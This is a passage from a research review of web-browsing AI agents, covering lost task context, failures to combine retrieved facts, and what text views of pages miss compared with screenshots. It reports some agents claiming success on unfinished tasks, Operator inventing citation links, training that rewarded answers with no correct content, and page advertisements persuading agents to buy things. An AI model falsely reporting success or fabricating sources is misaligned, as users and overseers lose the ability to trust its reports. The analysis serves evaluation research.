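In most failed runs, the agent used every available step. Agents that hit the limit without looping were often exploring the wrong part of a website, or the wrong website. Agents caught in a loop usually stayed in it, despite instructions to recognise loops and try something else. The mix of errors did not clearly change as the history grew.

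### Getting back to the right website

Chung and colleagues also recorded whether the agent got back to the right website at all:

| Model | Succeeded | Returned, then failed | Never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama 4 (up to 75,000 tokens) | 17.1 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.7 | 37.4 | 40.9 |

The success rates are lower than in the first breakdown, so the two probably cover different sets of runs. GPT-4.1 never returned to the right website in about 77% of its failures, and o4-mini never did in about 52% of its failures. Most of these agents carried on with the last inserted task. One was supposed to find the park map for Six Flags in Mexico, but it kept looking for restaurants on Yelp.

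An agent could return to the right website and still forget part of the task. One agent went back to Carnival's website to look for cruises but forgot that the user wanted to sail from Miami to the Bahamas. It ran a general search and stopped. This counts as a successful return, so the share that never returned understates how often agents forgot part of the task.

The comparison with the uninterrupted runs doesn't isolate the effect of a longer history, because inserting the other tasks also left the browser on an unrelated website. In the uninterrupted runs, the agent presumably started the second part where it had finished the first. Some of the drop may therefore come from having to navigate back, which would be extra work even with a short history. Moving the browser without adding any history would separate the two effects.

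The experiment is also closer to a user returning after several other errands than to a single long task. In one task, the earlier pages are usually at least related to the goal, and the agent seldom has a dozen finished jobs in its history to confuse with the current one. The inserted records contained no page text either, so they tested how well models find their way through old notes, not through the contents of old pages. (The developers of Probe to Act ran the reverse test, taking useful history away.)

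Chung and colleagues tried a repair in which the model, before each action, summarized whatever in the history mattered for the current task, and the harness added the summary to the input. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly improved the results of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In one case, an agent that had been looping inside an inserted task returned to the right task once it had the summary. In a few others, the agent continued with the inserted task even though the summary was relevant. The full history stayed in the input throughout, so the test does not show what would happen if the summary replaced it.

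### Trading one failure for another

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of handling an agent's history within a single task. Their agents answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages, but don't click around inside websites. When given the full history, the agents often gave up or gave a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the input was full. This also happened on questions that the same model answered correctly in most other attempts.

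The length of the history was only part of the problem. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed attempts more often ended this way. Telling the agent to keep searching barely changed the rate. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, it fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Shortening the history had a much larger effect. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp, with a limit of 100 turns (in percent, except the last column):

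| History policy | Correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Drop search results and pages older than three turns | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Drop all but the latest result at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Give parts of the search to sub-agents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

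Summarising cut the share of runs in which the agent gave up by 51 percentage points, to almost zero. But correct answers rose by only 11.6 points, and runs that ended with no answer rose by 38. Raising the threshold for summarising from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens brought the share of runs given up back up to 20.2% and cut unanswered runs to 16.0%, while accuracy barely changed (45.0%).

Xia and colleagues attribute this benefit to persistence, because the agent keeps looking when it has fewer failures in view. The unanswered runs are harder to interpret because some agents may have been exploring new leads when they ran out of turns, and others may have been repeating searches they no longer remembered.

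The best method of shortening the history also depended on the model. Sub-agents, which do part of the search and return only a summary, gave Qwen3.5 its best overall accuracy across three benchmarks. With GLM-4.7, they did worse than every other shortening method, though still better than keeping the full history.

### Stronger models, longer sessions

The four models that Chung and colleagues tested all came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones handle long histories much better. *CTXAgent* (2026) tested coding agents in long sessions where later tasks depend on earlier ones. In one session, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.6% of the scored turns and passed every memory check. Its scores were the same whether its input grew to 654,000 tokens or the harness shortened the history once to stay under 200,000. The run with the longer input cost $17.04, and the run with the shortened history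 cost $7.20.

This is a single programming session, where an agent can usually reopen a file and find it unchanged. Still, the input was more than four times as long as the one on which GPT-4.1 fell to 2.7%, so the drop was probably due in large part to the models of the time.

Strong models can also work with very little history. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol summarise their progress whenever the input reached a limit, then continue from the summary alone. The six sets of long tasks included FRAMES, whose questions require combining information from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. With limits of 48,000 tokens or less, accuracy was at most 4 points below the full-history result, and sometimes above it. On programming tasks, accuracy fell by at most about 3 points even when the agents restarted from a summary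 after every action.

None of these were browser tests, and current results on long computer tasks are less reassuring. In the OSWorld 2.0 paper, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model exceeded 10% on tasks that take well over two hours. The paper also reports that every agent it examined was weak at recovering and keeping track of hidden state, meaning information not on the current screen. The decline on longer tasks is not a measure of memory, however, because those tasks are also harder in other ways.

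A fixed-length summary also can't keep every detail of an ever-growing history, however good the model is. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and may later have to report any one of the results. After enough tosses, its summary can't hold them all. They propose storing the whole record outside the model's input and letting the agent search it when needed. For a web agent, that record would have to include the page text, which filters were on and how far down the page the agent had scrolled.

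## Finding the right pages but failing to combine them

An agent can open every page it needs, keep the text in its input, and still give a wrong answer. It also has to pick out the right facts and match each one to the right part of the question, a step researchers usually call synthesis.

Wrong answers come in several kinds. In this table, the first three examples come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See and Remember*, the paper that introduces V-GEMS, and the last two from *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026):

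| What went wrong | Question | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | Which team won basketball's 2025 Asia Cup, and who was the most valuable player? | Australia | Australia; Jaylin Galloway |
| Wrong fact selected | Which team came second? | Australia | China |
| Invented detail | Which team came second? | Japan | China |
| Miscounting | How many roles does the organising committee of the ETRA 2025 conference have? | 19 | 17 |
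| Premature stopping | Which Angry Birds animated series came out between 2022 and 2024? | Two titles | Those two and several others |

The tournament's results page has a row for 2025, with Australia first, China second and Iran third. The answer "Australia" comes from the wrong column of that row, an error Wang, Wang and colleagues label "Totally Incorrect". They label the answer "Japan" a "Hallucination" because it does not appear in the row. Their other categories are "Missing Key Info" for partial answers, "Imprecise" for answers such as "July 2023" when the date on the page is 21 July, and "Refusal" for runs in which the agent gives up.

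When an agent leaves the city out of its answer about Phonetics Forum 2027, the user may not be able to tell a partial answer from a premature stop. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) separates similar cases by checking the page that the agent cites. The agent made a synthesis error if the page contains the needed information but the answer misstates it, and a retrieval error if the page is irrelevant. Some cited pages don't exist, such as those behind three links that OpenAI's Operator made up in the style of Federal Reserve speeches and Reuters articles.

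### More answers, few of them right

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* introduces Parallel WebBench, a benchmark for questions that ask for several things at once. It has 350 hand-checked tasks and 1,329 easier ones that software rebuilt from older question sets. The researchers also trained WebExplorer-8B, a small open model for web research, with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times, then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

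They tested the model on 150 questions that they had kept out of the training, with a limit of 16 rounds and 16,000 tokens of input. These are the results for the best of three training mixtures:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a final answer | 50.7% | 96.0% |
| Whole answer correct | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| Element-wise F1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Element-wise F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. Precision, P, is the share of the items in the agent's answer that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the expected items that the agent gave:

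F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that answers the conference question with only the deadline has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is therefore 0.67, even though the answer as a whole counts as wrong.

Training produced 68 more final answers but only 17 more fully correct ones. The share of finished runs with a fully correct answer fell from 43% to 35%. The newly finished runs were probably on harder questions, so training may not have made the model worse at answering. But users had less reason than before to trust an answer they received.

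The gap between finishing a question and answering it correctly also appears without this training. GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers did not train, finished 99.3% of the questions with the same tools but answered 28.0% correctly. The 100 easier, rebuilt questions among the 150 raise these scores. On the 50 questions that people had checked, the trained model finished 92% and got 7 fully right, compared with 3 before training.

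### Loops, early stops and collapsed tables

The researchers then searched the failed runs for three patterns. The first, which they call a context-bound search loop, is at least five similar searches in a row that return nothing new. One question asked for the roles that two researchers had held at the VLDB Journal, a database journal, in each year from 2010 to 2015. An agent found a page in round 3, then spent rounds 7 to 12 on variants of one query that kept returning the same page.

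Another agent learned that one of the two had been founding editor-in-chief of PVLDB and the other its information director, but it still answered "not found" for all six years. The paper counts this as ignoring evidence. But PVLDB and the VLDB Journal are different publications, so the agent's answer was at least defensible.

The agents may have kept searching because they were looking for the exact wording of the question when the page used different words. This is a likelier cause than the one the pattern's name suggests, which is that early results no longer fit in the input. Raising the input limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens did improve one agent's F1 on the VLDB question from 0.33 to 0.67, but across all the questions, loops remained about as common and the average F1 of all three trained models fell slightly.

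The second pattern is early termination. The agent answers before using half of its rounds, with less than 60% of the expected items. In the Angry Birds example, one agent stopped after 5 of its 16 rounds. The training may have encouraged this, because its reward was:

R = R_correct + 0.3 R_format + 0.5 R_process

R_format rewards a properly structured answer, and R_process rewards productive use of the tools. An answer with no correct content could therefore score 0.8, as one did on a question about the game Illuvium. Giving no final answer would have scored less. The correctness score was also lenient. The Angry Birds answer received 0.78 even though it missed most of the titles.

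Early stops became more common when agents were allowed more rounds. For the best model, they rose from 11 runs with a limit of 8 rounds to 39 with a limit of 16. Part of this increase probably comes from how early stops are defined. A run that stops after seven rounds counts as early under the higher limit but not the lower one, and the median run used seven or eight.

The third pattern, synthesis collapse, is the clearest case of failing to combine evidence. The agent has retrieved at least 80% of the needed facts, but its answer has an F1 below 0.6. One agent had to list the submission deadlines for every track of ICSE 2002, a software engineering conference. It found the dates and then gave the same one for all eight tracks:

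| Track | Date the agent found | Date in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 18 September 2001 | 21 October 2001 |
| Technical papers | 25 September 2001 | 21 October 2001 |
| Workshops and tutorials | 21 October 2001 | 21 October 2001 |
| Doctoral symposium | 6 January 2002 | 21 October 2001 |

This agent already had the 64,000-token limit. Further searching would not have helped either, since it had read the correct dates.

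The best model gave 100 wrong or missing answers under the 16-round, 16,000-token limits. Of those runs, 25 contained a search loop, 39 stopped early and 18 showed synthesis collapse under this strict definition, with some runs in more than one group. The researchers propose checking that every requested item has evidence before the agent stops, and tying each part of the answer to a retrieved passage, but they tested neither proposal.

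### From 80% to 15%

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger share of failures in which the agent had the information but misused it. The benchmark has 870 data-science tasks on 29 websites. One type of task is to calculate average case numbers from a public health file and post the result on a forum.

Hsu and colleagues report that Browser Use completes 80% of WebVoyager tasks but only 15% of theirs. Their detailed results are slightly lower, at 12.9% with GPT-4o and 13.2% with Qwen2.5-72B. The newer GPT-5.1 reached 22.2%. Six people with data-science experience averaged about 90%, although they attempted only tasks with a reference answer.

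Many WebDS tasks require calculations, charts or file handling as well as synthesis, so the drop from 80% does not measure synthesis alone. Browser Use with GPT-4o completed 11.6% of the tasks that combine several sources on one site, close to its overall rate, and 6.6% of those that span several websites.

Annotators sorted the failed runs of several agents by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
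|---|---|
| Misused information that the agent had seen | 40.2% |
| Misinterpreted the request | 28.8% |
| Put too little or too much effort into parts of the task | 12.6% |
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 6.4% |
| Went to the wrong site or dataset | 4.4% |
| Did not notice whether an action had worked | 2.1% |
| Other | 5.5% |

In one run from the largest group, the agent opened the correct document about generative AI but left out the 12% bias figure. This group also includes runs where the agent took figures from a similar but incorrect dataset, which is arguably a failure to find the right source. But the group for misinterpreted requests includes answers to only part of a question, and some of those may be synthesis errors. So the 40.2% is a rough estimate, and it is not directly comparable with the 18% from Parallel WebBench.

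Other studies support the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. In *VeriWeb* (2025), another benchmark of long web tasks, the most common failures were wrong facts and incomplete answers, and agents that operate a browser gave incomplete answers especially often. But an incomplete answer doesn't show that the agent had found the missing items. *WebAggregator* (2025) describes 50 failed runs in which agents had retrieved all the references. Some misread the evidence, and others made small errors, such as rounding a number too early, that grew over later steps. But the paper's list of causes also includes failing to find the right sources, so it is unclear how strictly the researchers selected those runs.

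### When the page was already open

Wu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in WebWalker. One question, about a conference's "Inclusive Connections Lounge", required the agent to find the lounge's page and calculate a time from the information there. An agent could find the page and still get the time wrong.

The error could also arise before the calculation. WebWalker's critic writes the final answer from its notes, not from the original pages. If its notes included an event's start time but not its end time, the critic could not work out how long the event lasts, even though the agent had opened a page with both times.

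V-GEMS has a critic that works in the same way. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that "Missing Key Info" errors persisted even with all of V-GEMS's added components, including in runs where the agent had visited the correct pages. They call this a "retrieval-to-synthesis gap".

The size of that gap is unclear. A language model assigned the error categories, and its instructions define "Missing Key Info" as an answer that is correct but incomplete. They don't require the missing fact to be on a page the agent opened, so the category can include agents that found the missing fact but left it out as well as agents that never found it.

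### Counting outside the model

Language models sometimes lose count over a long run, so V-GEMS uses a separate component, the Symbolic Counter, to keep count. If the request contains a target number, N, the counter uses its quota mode, which adds each new item to the total, skips duplicates and ends the search when the total reaches N. Another mode counts everything on a list.

Suppose a user wants five papers about tone from the Phonetics Forum website:

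```
page opened        papers about tone                  count
Monday talks       Tone in Yoruba; Tone in Thai         2
Tuesday talks      Tone and Stress; Whispered Tone      4
Prize nominees     Tone in Yoruba                       4
Posters            Tone in Song                         5   stop
```

On the third page, the duplicate filter matches "Tone in Yoruba" to the earlier entry, so the total stays at four. The agent then finds a fifth paper and stops.

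The addition is exact, but the total is right only if the filter correctly judges which items are the same. If the prize page shortened the title to "Yoruba Tone", the filter might treat it as a new paper, and the agent would stop with four papers and a count of five. The filter could also merge two different papers with similar titles. Unrecognised duplicates commonly inflated agents' lists in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of 900 research questions (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

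If the site had only four papers about tone, the explorer would never reach its target of five. Its instructions forbid it to stop before then, so it would have to keep searching until something else ended the run. Gupta and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist".

Stopping at N saves time, but it can prevent the agent from checking its answer. The organisers might have announced on a later page that they had withdrawn "Tone in Thai", and the agent would never open it. (The paper describes the stop as immediate, but the explorer's prompt permits the agent to answer once it reaches the target and doesn't require it to.) A request for the five longest papers would be harder still, because the agent has to see every paper before it can choose. If the counter treated "five" as a quota, the agent could stop at the first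 five it found.

For a question such as "How many people are on the programme committee?", the counter uses its exhaustive mode. Suppose the site lists 20 names on the first page, 20 on the second and 7 on the third. The agent follows the "next page" links until it finds none on the third page, then reports 47. Without the counter, a model might report only the 20 names on the first page or add up the names incorrectly.

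The exhaustive mode treats a page without a "next page" link as the end of the list. Some websites instead use infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the visitor moves down the page. If the committee page worked this way, the agent would see the first 20 names and no link, and would report 20 as the total.

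## What a text-only view of a page misses

The agent that reports 20 committee members instead of 47 has read and counted its text correctly. The other 27 names were never in its input. Infinite scrolling is one of several ways in which the text an agent receives can differ from the page a visitor sees. Here are eight, all on the Phonetics Forum website:

| Gap | What a visitor sees | What the agent's text contains |
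|---|---|---|
| Text in an image | A banner reading "Porto, 6–9 September" | `image ''` |
| Canvas drawing | A floor plan with the lecture rooms marked | `canvas ''` |
| Unlabelled icon | A magnifying glass that opens the search box | `button ''` |
| Embedded frame | A ticket company's registration form | `iframe ''` |
| Layout | Talks in two columns, headed Monday and Tuesday | "Monday Tuesday Tone in Thai Whispered Tone" |
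| Pop-up | A cookie notice covering the "Register" button | `button 'Register'`, as usual |
| Late loading | 47 names, after scrolling | The first 20 names |
| Contradictory label | A picture reading "Conference hotel: full" | `image 'Conference hotel: rooms available'` |

A better harness could include the registration form and the two columns in the text. The agent would still need to view the banner and the floor plan as images, and to scroll before the missing names appear.

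### Missing from the DOM

For an ordinary image, the DOM stores the file's address and any description the site's author wrote. The word "Porto" exists only as pixels in the image file, so printing the DOM in any format won't produce it.

A canvas is a blank rectangle on which the page's scripts draw. The DOM may contain only a single `<canvas>` element, whether the drawing is a floor plan, a chart or a row of buttons. Li and colleagues, who developed Probe to Act, call such buttons "ghost elements" because a visitor can click them but they are missing from the agent's text.

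Icons are a milder case. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* points out that a button with an icon but no label has no accessible name. The HTML may still contain a hint, such as a class called `icon-search`, but the accessibility tree omits it.

Missing labels are common, at least in phone apps. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens that developers use to train computer-use agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls, 73% had none, or 69% if hint text, such as the grey prompt in an empty text box, counts as a description. An agent may still be able to identify some of these elements from a nearby label or from text inside them, and labels may be missing more or less often on websites than in apps.

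The DOM can also contain the wrong characters. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes websites that store rarely used characters in place of digits and load a special font that draws them as digits. A text agent gets gibberish where a visitor sees a normal number. One site had disguised only 3.5% of a line, but that part was the number the agent needed. The WebFovea agent works mainly from screenshots, but when it reads text from such a page, its harness replaces each disguised character with "?" and reports how many it replaced, to signal to the model that something is missing.

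### Left out by the harness

In other cases the browser has the information, but the harness doesn't pass it on. An embedded frame is a separate page, with its own DOM, that the browser displays inside the main page. A harness that reads only the main page's DOM gets the frame element but none of the frame's contents.

An early version of WebFovea had a related fault. Its harness checked whether a click had worked by looking for changes in the main page only. When a click inside a frame succeeded, the harness told the model there was "no detectable change", and the model abandoned the action.

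The browser also calculates where everything goes on the screen, and most text views leave this out. In the example, nobody could tell from the text which talk is on Monday. Koh and colleagues saw a similar problem on pages with many small pictures close together, where the accessibility tree often had too little information to tell neighbouring elements apart. On VisualWebArena's copy of Reddit, replacing the tree with numbered boxes on the screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from 12.4% to 17.1%. On the shopping site, the change made almost no difference.

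A text view can follow the screen much more closely. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) describes an extractor for phone-sized apps that lists only visible elements, in layout order. If something covers half a label, the extractor keeps only the characters still visible. It still leaves out plain badges and dividers. It also leaves out any text that a stylesheet adds, but the apps it was built for had no such text.

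Many research agents get much barer text. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this hurts their performance, using GPT-5.6-Luna for every agent. The test included 100 questions from WideSearch, where the agent fills in a table from many sources, and 100 tasks from WebArena-Verified, where it operates a website. Some agents were designed for search and read cleaned-up text, while others were designed for browsing and read accessibility trees.

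Agents that read pages as clean text and agents that read them as accessibility trees each did worse on the task they were not designed for. Clean text suits gathering facts from many pages, but it often omits the buttons and input fields that an agent needs to operate a page. Accessibility trees keep these controls, but they are so long and noisy that reading many of them fills the model's context window.

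Kim and colleagues then gave one agent both forms of text. It scored 66.0% on WideSearch, about the same as the search agents' average, and 74.0% on WebArena-Verified, where the browsing agents averaged 54.7%. But it used nearly four times as many input tokens per call as the search agents and over seven times as many as the browsing agents. It often opened the same page in both forms, to find something one form lacked or to check that nothing was missing. Because both forms were text, the agent would still have missed a city that appears only in a picture.

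### Hidden until the agent acts

Switching to a screenshot doesn't help if the page has not displayed the information yet. Websites often keep detail behind tabs, folding panels and "Show more" links, which *CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls progressive disclosure. Sometimes the hidden text is already in the DOM, and a harness that extracts more than the visible text could include it. In other cases the browser fetches it only when someone opens the panel, so neither the text nor the screenshot contains it before then.

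Some charts and maps show their values only while the mouse pointer is over them. WebFovea failed all five test tasks that needed such values. After Han gave it a hover action and corrected where its clicks landed, it solved four. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* warns developers that complex hover effects and shifting layouts don't work for agents.

On one version of TimeWarp's news site, the search box is hidden until the agent clicks an icon, and Ishmam and Marino report that this often caused errors.

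On the committee page, a screenshot would show the same first few names as the text. The agent has to scroll to see the rest, and it has little reason to if the list looks complete.

### Why agents keep reading the text

An agent can be rigid and keep reading text when the information is only on the rendered page. Sometimes the harness provides only text, as WebWalker's does for its explorer and critic, so a better text model would have the same problem.

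Other agents can take a screenshot but have no reason to. Suppose the text of the "Venue" page is:

```
Venue
The conference takes place in the Faculty of Arts, ten minutes'
walk from the central station. Lunch is included in the fee.
```

When an event page names the city only in an image, the text the agent receives still reads like a complete page. No error message shows that something is missing, as one would for a broken link. An agent that reads the accessibility tree also gets `image ''`, but this is only a weak hint because many websites are full of unnamed decorative images. The agent may conclude that the organisers have not announced the city, search the rest of the site, or guess.

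Giving agents a screenshot at every step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when entries were missing from the text, even though the screenshot still showed everything.

A warning may not stop an agent from looping. In ten tasks where WebFovea was stuck in a loop, Han added a note after each action that had changed nothing on the page. The model mentioned the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating the action, and all ten tasks still failed.

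WebFovea also had a tool for checking a number on the screenshot against the page's text, whereas a text agent needs to check the text against the screenshot. The prompt gave a fixed rule for when to use the tool, and the model used it in five of six test tasks. The tool fixed none of those five, because the model searched for short labels that matched many places on the page. These are very small tests of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, but they suggest that an extra view helps only if the agent also searches for the right thing.

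### How often vision matters

Ishmam and Marino checked how many of TimeWarp's 231 goals depend on what the page looks like. Two annotators judged whether pictures, colours, icons or layout were required or helpful for each goal. They agreed on 211 goals, and an adjudicator settled the rest.

Visual information was relevant to 59 goals (25.5%). The share was highest for the shop, at 24 of 64 goals, and lowest for goals that span several sites, at 7 of 50. Only the shop had goals that required product pictures, such as naming the colour of a camera adapter. The 25.5% therefore includes many goals that an agent could complete without vision, although vision would help.

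An agent could reach the other 172 goals from text alone, which helps explain why text agents stay competitive on TimeWarp. The same small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed 24.3% of tasks from HTML, 23.0% from the accessibility tree and 0.6% from plain screenshots. Some of that gap may come from difficulty selecting elements rather than reading the page, because the actions listed in the paper refer to elements by number and a plain screenshot doesn't show those numbers.

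VisualWebArena is at the other extreme, because Koh and colleagues chose all 910 of its tasks to require visual understanding. These were their results in 2024:

| Model | Input | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 7.25% |
| GPT-4 | Tree with image captions | 12.75% |
| GPT-4V | Tree with captions, and a screenshot | 15.05% |
| GPT-4V | Set-of-Marks screenshot and list, with captions | 16.37% |
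| People | The web page | 88.70% |

More than half of the improvement came from captions, which are text. Even with marked screenshots, GPT-4V failed about five tasks in six, so being unable to see the page was only part of the difficulty. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Li and colleagues report a 54.1% success rate for Gemini 3 Pro with marked screenshots and the page's text.

Screenshots can add little on tasks not selected for their visual content. Qiu and colleagues ran AgentOccam, a web agent from 2024, with GPT-5 on 182 tasks adapted from WebArena. It completed 69.2% with the accessibility tree alone and 70.3% when it also had screenshots, a difference of two tasks.

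How often vision matters depends on the site. TimeWarp covers an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and the share of tasks where vision matters would probably be higher on sites built around maps or charts.

### The banner that R1 never noticed

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) had people submit their own tasks, then choose the better of two agents' attempts. All five models ran in Browser Use and received a list of the page's elements. Four also received a marked screenshot, but the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, could not process images.

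Pop-ups were a recurring problem, so the researchers set 80 further tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner reliably appeared. A language model then read the record of each run and judged what had happened:

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
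| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

R1 never noticed the banner, yet it reported success far more often than any other model. The last column counts successes the agents reported, and the judge did not check their answers. Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 could not tell its task was incomplete and that it misled users. However, the headlines behind a banner are often still in the DOM, so R1 may have answered some questions correctly without closing the banner.

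The results are stronger evidence that models with screenshots detect pop-ups than that they can deal with them. Claude 3.7 detected the banner every time but closed it in only 6 runs.

R1 also came first in the users' votes on 109 tasks of their own. That is a small sample for ranking five models, but R1's performance on ordinary tasks clearly wasn't ruined by its inability to see the page.

### Screenshots fail too

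An early version of WebFovea clicked in the wrong place every time. Its harness sent screenshots 1,920 pixels wide, and the model's API shrank them to about 1,440 before they reached the model. A button at (1200, 800) on the page therefore appeared at (900, 600) in the model's image. The model correctly returned those coordinates, and the harness clicked at (900, 600) on the full-size page.

After Han corrected the scale, three clicks that had missed by 122 to 189 pixels landed within 5 pixels of their targets. The number of test tasks solved rose from 8 to 20 out of 24, but that version also included other changes.

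Screenshots can also lack information that the DOM has. The browser draws the options of a standard drop-down menu outside the page, so they don't appear in the image. In one run the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up, although the DOM contained every option.

Models can easily misread small details in images. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4V completed 13.4% of the tasks that required reading text in images and 16.9% of the others. Newer models are likely to do better.

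An agent that relies on a page's appearance can fail more often after a redesign. TimeWarp includes six designs of each website. Across these designs, Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% with marked screenshots and from 20.4% to 27.8% with HTML.

Images can also be expensive. WebFovea used an average of 10,600 input tokens per step, almost entirely because it sent the five latest screenshots at every step. A run of 100 tasks cost $170 to $230. Sending only the latest screenshot would cost much less.

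### Labels that mislead

An agent that reads only text may try to book a hotel that is full because a picture's description still lists rooms as available. The organisers may have forgotten to update the description when they changed the picture. Software has trouble finding such errors. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* used a list of keywords to catch uninformative descriptions, but a keyword list misses any description that is fluent and wrong.

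Misleading text can also be deliberate. Web pages mix the site's own content with advertisements and widgets from other companies. Browsers limit what each element can do according to its type and origin. Iqbal argues that text and screenshots both discard this information, so the model receives an advertisement and the site's own checkout button as the same kind of content. If an advertisement persuades the agent, the agent can act on it with the user's authority, for example by buying something. The browser's own records are unreliable about who wrote what. On the pages Iqbal tested, they attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

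Comparing the text with the screenshot would expose the hotel's outdated description, because the two disagree, but not a "Continue" button that places an order, because its label is the same in both. A form can also contain hidden fields, which appear neither in the accessibility tree nor on the screen but which the browser submits with the rest of the form.

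## Deciding when to look at the rendered page

An agent can get the deadline from the text of the "Important dates" page, but on the "Venue" page it has to look at the banner, and nothing in the text indicates this. Adding a vision-language model (VLM) therefore solves only part of the problem, because the system also needs a way to decide when the agent should use it.

Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, avoid the decision with an agent that works only from screenshots. Hsu, Xu and colleagues, in *DEPART*, let a planner that reads text ask for visual help. V-GEMS, P2A and Avenir-Web each divide the work differently:

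| System | What it starts from | What triggers another look |
|---|---|---|
| V-GEMS | Text | A low score for the page's text |
| P2A | Text and a screenshot | The model asks for a closer view |
| Avenir-Web | A screenshot | An action fails, so it turns to the page's structure |
| Surfer 2 | A screenshot | Nothing, because it never receives the DOM |
| DEPART | Text | The planner asks for a visual check |

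### V-GEMS: a score for each page

When V-GEMS opens a page, it first estimates whether the text is good enough to work from. This estimate, the Understanding Score, has four parts:

Φ = S_qual + S_rel + S_struct + S_spec

If Φ is above a threshold τ, a text model handles the page. Otherwise, a VLM does.

The first part measures the quality of the text:

S_qual = f_len(|O|) + 10 × |O|_valid / |O| + S_fmt

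|O| is the number of characters in the text, and |O|_valid is the number that are not gibberish. The function f_len gives fewer points to a nearly empty page, which may consist of images, and to a very long one, which may be full of leftover code. S_fmt rewards headings and lists.

S_rel is the text's relevance to the user's question, from 0 to 40. A language model gives 40 points for a direct answer or key evidence, 30 for useful supporting information or clear cues, and 0 for irrelevant text.

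The third part measures how clearly the page is organised:

S_struct = 5 × I(n_para ≥ 3) + f_nav(n_btn) + S_dense

The term I(n_para ≥ 3) is 1 if the page has at least three paragraphs and 0 otherwise. The function f_nav is highest when the page has between 5 and 30 links and buttons. S_dense concerns crowded controls, but the paper gives no formula for it.

The last part starts at 15 and loses points if the page's metadata suggests an image gallery, a captcha or a complex error page:

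S_spec = max(0, 15 − Σ p_i)

Wang, Wang and colleagues don't publish values for the threshold, the penalties p_i, f_len, S_fmt, f_nav or S_dense, so any worked example needs some invented numbers. They call the threshold "learned" but don't describe any training for it.

Here are possible scores for the two pages that answer the conference question, and for the website's privacy policy:

| Part of the score | Important dates | Venue | Privacy policy |
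|---|---|---|---|
| Length (assumed) | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Legible share × 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Formatting (assumed) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance (published scale, assumed ratings) | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| At least three paragraphs | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Links and buttons (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Crowded controls (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 minus penalties (none assumed) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 86 | 74 | 53 |

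With an assumed threshold of 60, V-GEMS handles "Important dates" correctly. But it reads "Venue" as text, because the page is fluent and clearly about the conference's location, so it misses Porto. It also uses the VLM on the privacy policy, even though that page has no useful pictures.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. V-GEMS would use the VLM on "Venue" only if the threshold were at least 74, and then it would also use the VLM on the privacy policy. The exact totals depend on the assumed values, but most of the difference between the two pages' totals comes from relevance, which has a published scale.

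Wang, Wang and colleagues want low relevance to trigger the VLM because the answer may be in a banner or an icon. This makes sense when the answer is in a picture and the page has little text about it. But low relevance often means the agent has opened the wrong page, and apart from the gallery penalty, the score doesn't depend on whether the page has any pictures.

A stricter relevance rating could help. If the language model gave "Venue" 10 points because it names no city, the total would fall to 54 and V-GEMS would look at the banner. But the rating prompt has no instruction to look for missing information. It contains the question and the page's text but not the critic's notes, so the rating can't reflect that the agent already has the deadline and now needs only the city.

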